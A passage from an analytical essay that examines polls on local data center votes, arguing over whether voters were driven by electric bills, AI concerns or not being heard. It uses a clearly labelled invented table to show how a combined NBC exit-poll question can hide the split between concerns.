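Bills came first, and their 8-point lead over AI harms is too large to be chance. But more than three-quarters of voters named another worry or none, and AI harms tied for second. The 15% share for AI harms is close to the 14% of opponents who told Gallup in their own words that they disliked or distrusted AI. Because the poll recorded only each voter's main worry, it doesn't show how many of the people who chose bills were also worried about AI or would like it regulated.

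Lundry cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. But a local ban is a poor way to keep bills down. Utilities usually spread the cost of new power plants and lines among customers across their territory, so residents of a town that rejects a data center may pay higher bills anyway if it is built in the next county. Voters may not know this, or they may also object to the data center itself.

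Lundry's argument about visibility would work just as well if data centers stood for AI instead of grocery prices. People who have no vote on chatbots or plans to automate their jobs can still vote against the data center that runs the AI. If people use a ballot measure to protest something they can't otherwise influence, the result looks the same whether that is AI, grocery prices or something else.

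TrueDot found a third possible motive. Twenty-eight percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. Lundry infers that much of the anger is about who gets a say. The Wilmington result is consistent with this, since voters there overruled their council on a project that was no longer going ahead. But the Harwood and Grove City results are not, because the measures there offered the public a hearing or a vote and drew far less support than a simple rejection.

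NBC's question covers two subjects at once, so its 56% can't show that AI mattered to most voters and doesn't count against Lundry on that basis. A voter who cares only about a local well and a voter who cares only about losing a job to AI would both call "AI and data centers" a major factor. In the invented examples below, the total is always 56%.

| Invented example, % of voters for whom it was a major factor | Data centers only | AI only | Both | Total |
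|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mostly about data centers | 45 | 5 | 6 | 56 |
| Mostly about AI | 5 | 45 | 6 | 56 |
| Mostly about both | 5 | 5 | 46 | 56 |

Lundry's view would be right in the first example and wrong in the second. In the third, most of these voters would care about both, but the total wouldn't show it. News reports also differ on what NBC asked. Lundry describes the item as "AI and data centers", while DCD's *NBC exit poll* (2026) describes it as "AI data centers". The second wording names a single thing, but it doesn't show whether voters cared about the building or the AI inside it. DCD adds that 87% called the issue a factor of some size, and that Democrats were especially likely to do so. The answer also doesn't show which side a voter was on, since someone who wanted more data centers could call them a major factor too.

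NBC could have separated views on AI from views on data centers by asking every voter one question about each and publishing a crosstab of the answers.

The University of Massachusetts researchers also argue in TPM that public concern about data centers gives Democrats an electoral incentive to regulate AI. But in their survey, people who opposed a local data center mainly cited the environment (28%) and quality of life (15%), which AI safety rules would do little to protect. Democrats may well have that incentive, but the better evidence for it is that about two-thirds of Americans say the government does too little to regulate AI.
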